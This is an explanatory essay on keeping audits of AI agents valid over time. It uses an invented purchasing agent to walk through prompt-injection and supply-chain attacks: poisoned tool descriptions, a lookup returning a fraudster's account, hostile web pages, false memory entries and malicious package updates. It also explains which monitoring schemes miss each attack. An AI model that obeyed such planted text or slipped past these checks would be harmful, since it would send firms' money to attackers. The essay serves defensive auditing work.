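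A month later, He Yi, Binance's co-chief executive, said the theft may have been linked to overly broad access rights that the company granted while introducing its AI tools. InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports this and adds that the final technical cause is not yet known. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026) reports that staff will now get only the information their jobs require. Binance has not published what the AI tool was allowed to do, so it is unclear whether narrower permissions would have stopped the attackers or only slowed them down.

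### Whether prompt injection can be solved

In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that prompt injection may never be fully fixed in the way SQL injection can be. OpenAI wrote the same month that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be completely solved. Anthropic had said in November that no browser agent was immune. Shaw takes a similar view of prompt-based defences, which make attacks harder but leave instructions and data in the same stream of text.

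Researchers who separate planning from reading are more confident. Foerster and colleagues say this design makes it structurally impossible for an attack to add actions outside the user's intent. Google DeepMind has produced evidence for both views, since its researchers built CaMeL and also carried out the successful attacks on Gemini 4 Argon.

The two sides mostly mean different things by "solved". CaMeL and its successors come close to preventing planted text from adding a step to an agent's plan, provided that the planner reads only trusted text and the interpreter has no exploitable flaws. But the pessimists are right if "solved" means that hostile text can't cause any harm, because an agent that uses outside information can act on false information, as people do.

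Better models could make successful injections rare enough for many firms to tolerate. The stricter designs protect better against a determined attacker but are less flexible. The purchasing firm could accept a fixed plan for toner orders, because the steps hardly vary. But whenever a new supplier's website has its own ordering procedure, the firm would have to give up that protection or place the order by hand.

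## Audits with conditions, expiry dates and renewal

A firm tests its agent's defences on one configuration, parts of which will later change. An auditor can allow for this by stating when the audit result stops applying. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that every certificate list the conditions it depends on and be downgraded, pending review, if any of them changes materially.

### A certificate for the purchasing agent

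Srivastava would also give each piece of evidence an owner, a review date and a list of events that would cancel it. Permission to run the agent would then end no later than the earliest fixed expiry date among the evidence supporting that permission.

For the purchasing agent, assuming the improved audit with 300 independent invoice attacks, such a certificate might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
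|---|---|
| Tested | The agent as deployed on day 0, with saved copies or hashes of its harness, instructions, packages, memory, permissions and tool definitions, and the name of its hosted model |
| Result A | No wrong payment in 300 invoice attacks, so a failure rate of at most about 1% on such attacks, with 95% confidence |
| Result B | The harness rejected every payment request above 200 euros, including requests sent to it without the model |
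| Assumptions | The lookup returns correct account details, and the provider has not altered the model |
| Not tested | Web pages, skills, and payments made outside the harness |
| Cancelled by | A change to any part a result depends on, a failed assumption, or a wrong payment |
| Who responds | The office manager, who gets the alerts and can stop the agent |
| Expires | Day 90 |

The 90 days match the longest authorisation that Srivastava suggests for systems needing the closest monitoring. Srivastava chose that default as an illustration and did not derive it from data. The certificate names a person to respond because nobody at the aerospace company that Levy and Berger describe knew who would get an alert.

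Later events affect the two results differently:

| Event | Result A (invoices) | Result B (payment limit) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 5: the lookup's description gains a sentence | Suspended until someone reviews it and reruns the test | Stands |
| Day 6: a toner page demands a licence fee | Stands, but never covered web pages | Stands |
| Day 9: an employee installs the VAT skill | Cancelled | Needs a retest if the skill's scripts can reach the harness's settings |
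| Day 12: the lookup's owner changes its code but not its description | No longer holds, but nobody at the firm can tell | Stands |
| Day 15: someone raises the limit to 5,000 euros | Says nothing about larger bills | Cancelled |
| Day 17: the firm starts buying abroad | Doesn't apply to foreign invoices | Stands |
| Day 20: the provider replaces the model | Cancelled | Stands |

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) distinguishes evidence that is no longer valid from evidence that is valid but doesn't apply. When the firm starts buying abroad, the invoice test is still an accurate record of how the agent handled domestic invoices, but it can't support a claim about foreign ones. The agent hasn't changed, so comparing its parts with their day-0 versions wouldn't reveal this problem.

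The change to the lookup's code on day 12 is more dangerous because it makes an assumption false while the certificate is still in force. A condition in a certificate helps only if somebody can check it.

### Four ways to renew an audit

A firm can repeat its audit on fixed dates, after someone announces a change, after the firm's own software detects one, or when continuous monitoring raises an alarm. The table is based on the assumption that the firm audits a copy of the deployed agent, including its memory and settings, every 90 days.

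| Attack | Fixed dates | Declared change | Detected change | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lookup's owner adds instructions to its description | Up to 90 days late | Missed | Caught at the next comparison, before the model reads them | Caught once the agent does something unusual |
| The lookup returns a fraudster's account number | Up to 90 days late, and only if testers check the number elsewhere | Missed | Missed | Caught before payment if the harness compares it with the last account paid |
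| A toner page demands 4 euros | Missed unless the tests include web pages | Missed | Missed | Caught at the first payment if new payees raise an alarm |
| A false note enters the memory | Up to 90 days late, if a test request retrieves it | Missed | Found quickly, but among many honest notes | Caught once the agent acts on it |
| A package update steals the payment key | Missed by tests of behaviour | Caught before installation if a reviewer spots the code | Held back by the lock file until someone approves it | Caught when the key leaves the machine or the bank sees odd payments |

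If audits take place every 90 days, a change that arrives at a random time is in place for an average of 45 days before the next audit. An attacker who knows the dates can make a change just after an audit and have nearly 90 days before the next.

Declared changes mostly come from honest people, but they are still worth acting on because the firm can test an update for accidental problems before using it.

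Hash comparisons are fast and take little computing power, but they cover only the parts the firm can see, and somebody still has to judge each new version.

Monitoring can respond to all five attacks because it tracks what the agent does, but often only after the agent has done it. It also depends on rules set in advance. An alarm for payments above 150 euros would never go off for 4-euro licences, however many the agent bought.

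Srivastava adds scheduled drills, in which testers deliberately cause a failure to see whether the safeguards and monitors work. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends matching the method to how fast each thing changes. It recommends assessing a company's governance every six or twelve months, carrying out a review after each release or incident, and monitoring settings and behaviour automatically. The purchasing firm could compare hashes whenever it loads a tool, monitor every payment and repeat the full audit each quarter.

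### How far the proposals have been tested

Live certification, which *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes for large AI companies, has not been trialled. It borrows from information security, where certified organisations have to keep their controls working between audits, and from aviation, where an organisation has to seek an amendment to its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. The paper acknowledges that AI systems may change far more often than the products in those industries, and sometimes so subtly that nobody notices.

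Levy and Berger's framework is for agents that employees without engineering training build for themselves. It turns what the employee knows about the task into a "readiness contract", a list of conditions that software can check, such as whether the source documents are reachable, whether each tool returns the expected fields and whether the agent has an owner. Levy and Berger built a prototype auditor as a custom version of ChatGPT and tested it on six scenarios, having written down the correct finding for each. Its findings matched theirs in all six. In the two scenarios where evidence was missing, it reported that it couldn't verify the agent. But Levy and Berger wrote the scenarios themselves, none involved an attacker, and they didn't measure how often the auditor would miss faults or raise false alarms.

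Srivastava's R-BED framework has the most detailed rules for cancelling evidence. The effect of a change depends on its size and on how much the evidence relies on the changed part. In the invented refund-agent example, a major model update cancels one of four pieces of evidence, requires a retest of another and a review of a third, and doesn't affect the fourth. A script reproduces the arithmetic, but the public software package doesn't include the register of evidence. Srivastava also lists seven untested hypotheses about the method's value.

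Shajari's assurance-conditioned authorization has a working prototype. It ties an agent's permissions to the evidence behind them, so that the permissions shrink when the evidence stops applying. Each set of permissions has a version number, and every approved action carries the number under which it was approved. Shajari added this to an open-source trading agent with a simulated broker and ran six scenarios:

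- When the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated, its maximum order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and it could only propose trades for a person to approve. Its permissions returned when the market did.
- Replacing the model also reduced the agent's permissions, while changing the colour theme of a dashboard had no effect.
- The system refused an order approved under the old permissions before it reached the broker.
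- A cautious and a more risk-tolerant policy produced different limits from the same evidence.
- The system blocked trades of a kind that nobody had authorised.

These results show that the software responds correctly to a change that has been reported to it, but not that it would detect a poisoned tool. An outside broker might also still carry out an outdated order that had already left the system. For the purchasing agent, the method could block all payments that no human had approved as soon as the lookup's description changed, and allow them again after a retest.

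### What counts as a material change

Each of these schemes needs a rule for which changes matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that accountants have thresholds for this, but that there is no consensus yet on how large a change in an AI system should trigger a new certification.

Suppose the lookup's owner changes "adress" to "address" in the tool's description. The hash no longer matches, though almost nobody would call the change material. When a small change affects a part that the evidence critically depends on, Srivastava's default rules call for a person to confirm that the evidence still holds. Here that would take seconds. But changing one letter in a web address can send data to a stranger, so the firm has to judge the change itself and not rely on the owner's label of "minor fix". Srivastava leaves open how to handle many small changes that add up, but suggests that each organisation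 set a limit.

Shajari's method would reassess the agent's permissions after the correction and presumably leave them unchanged. None of the six scenarios was like this. They covered changes that clearly mattered and one that was clearly irrelevant, but most disputes about material change will be about cases in between.

**A new indirect dependency.** Version 2.3.1 of the invoice reader fixes a small bug but also adds a package from a maintainer the firm doesn't know. The version number makes the update look minor, but the new code can run with the same access as the reader, and the Mastra attackers got in through an addition like this. The change is material for security even if the agent behaves as before. If the reader runs in a sandbox without access to the payment key, the firm has less to check, but it should still rerun the invoices because the new package could alter the extracted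 text.

**A new memory entry.** The agent writes to its memory on almost every run, so a certificate that every entry cancelled would rarely last a day. But if no entry cancelled it, the false rule about toner licences would escape review. The firm could decide which entries cancel the certificate by what they can influence. A note that a delivery came late might affect which supplier the agent prefers, while a note about fees or account numbers can cause it to send money to the wrong place. The simplest solution is to stop the agent from taking payees and account numbers from its memory, which makes most entries immaterial to the payment tests. Otherwise, somebody has to review the entries that concern payments, and the harness has to record where each one came from.

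### Laws, standards and certificates in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has a rule on material change, but it doesn't apply yet. A "high-risk" AI system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the legal requirements. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the first assessment didn't foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force have moved the high-risk deadlines. According to NetLaw, the duties now start on December 2, 2027 for listed uses, which include recruitment and education, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. An agent that buys toner would probably not count as high-risk.

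For a high-risk agent, it is unclear whether a third party's change would trigger a new assessment. Schnurr considers a recruitment system whose vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one. Whether this requires a new assessment depends partly on whether the first one anticipated such updates, which gives providers a reason to define its scope broadly. In another example, a hospital's risk-scoring system receives a planned update that improves it. A second system, which uses those scores to decide when to alert nurses, may then work less well even though nobody has changed it. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification. A poisoned tool could cause the same problem, and a hostile web page is even harder to describe as a change to the system. In June the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the rule.

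The rule may also discourage honest reporting. Agent Liability EU reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, objected to a "loophole" under which systems sold before December 2027 can stay exempt from the high-risk requirements until somebody substantially modifies them. Owners who want to keep the exemption will have a reason to report substantial changes as minor.

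The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, defines substantial modification similarly. Schnurr writes that assessing a software update under the draft guidance involves checking whether it makes new attacks possible, which is a useful check for agents too. The Commission has since published guidance, announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*.

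US government work on agent security so far consists of drafts and voluntary advice, and none of it has produced a rule on when to retest an agent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and Pillsbury describes comment periods and listening sessions for it in the spring. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued a NIST series on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft list of terms for attacks on AI systems, including agents, with comments open until December 18.

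The closest advice to such a rule is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA. It recommends testing the monitors themselves and, after an incident, checking that the agent is contained before letting it resume work. However, it is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It also defines an incident as something the agent did without direction from its operator or an adversary, so obeying a planted instruction would not count. Banks have a similar gap, because the model-risk guidance US regulators issued in April leaves out agentic AI, according to Srivastava.

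OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common security flaws, has a 2026 top ten risks for agents, which Shajari summarises. The list includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, supply-chain compromise and memory poisoning. One of its examples is a purchasing agent that gets a purchase approved, then completes it after the user has lowered the spending limit. OWASP recommends authorising each action separately and setting permissions to expire. These measures would catch the lowered limit, but not a tool that had begun to return false account numbers. The list is guidance, so it doesn't oblige anyone to retest an agent.

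Certification is mostly voluntary too. Organisations can be certified under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but the certificate covers their processes for managing AI and isn't a test result for a particular agent. AIUC-1, a private standard for agents, called for technical tests at least every quarter and renewal every year at its launch in 2025. If a third party made a change the day after a test, a fixed schedule would not trigger another test in response.

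### Cost, false confidence and responsibility

Repeated audits may cost more than they save. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with great uncertainty, that its most basic level of audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, and that levels needing continuous access could cost several million dollars a year. Those figures are for auditing a leading AI company, whereas the purchasing firm can rerun its 300 stored invoices automatically. Its larger expense is the staff time spent reviewing changes. Srivastava's method reduces this work by repeating only the tests that a change affects, and EU product rules likewise don't require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects that a modification doesn't affect. Levy and Berger recommend light checks for informal agents and strict ones for agents that handle legal or financial work. Nobody has measured whether these savings are large enough to make repeated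 audits worthwhile, and keeping the list of dependencies up to date also takes work.

Monitoring can also make a firm too confident. A week without alarms may mean that nothing went wrong, or that the monitor was checking the wrong thing. Drills help, but a few drills provide only weak evidence. In Srivastava's invented example, monitoring led to timely action in all ten drills, yet the 95% interval for its true success rate still starts at 69%. If the monitor is itself a language model, its provider can change it too, as Levy and Berger point out about their own auditor. There is therefore good reason to test monitors with planted failures and to record anything unmonitored as unknown. Monitoring is still worthwhile because it may be the firm's only chance of noticing that the lookup has changed.

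The purchasing firm should certify the lookup because it chose to depend on it and decides how much money the agent can send based on its answers. The hardest objection is that this seems unfair, since the firm didn't write the lookup and can't inspect it. But the firm can ask for a contract that requires the owner to give notice of changes to the lookup, check account numbers against past payments, and lower the payment limit for suppliers it hasn't paid before. The certificate should record anything the firm can't verify. If the owner promises notice and then changes the code in secret, the breach of contract may help the firm recover its money but won't stop the payment.
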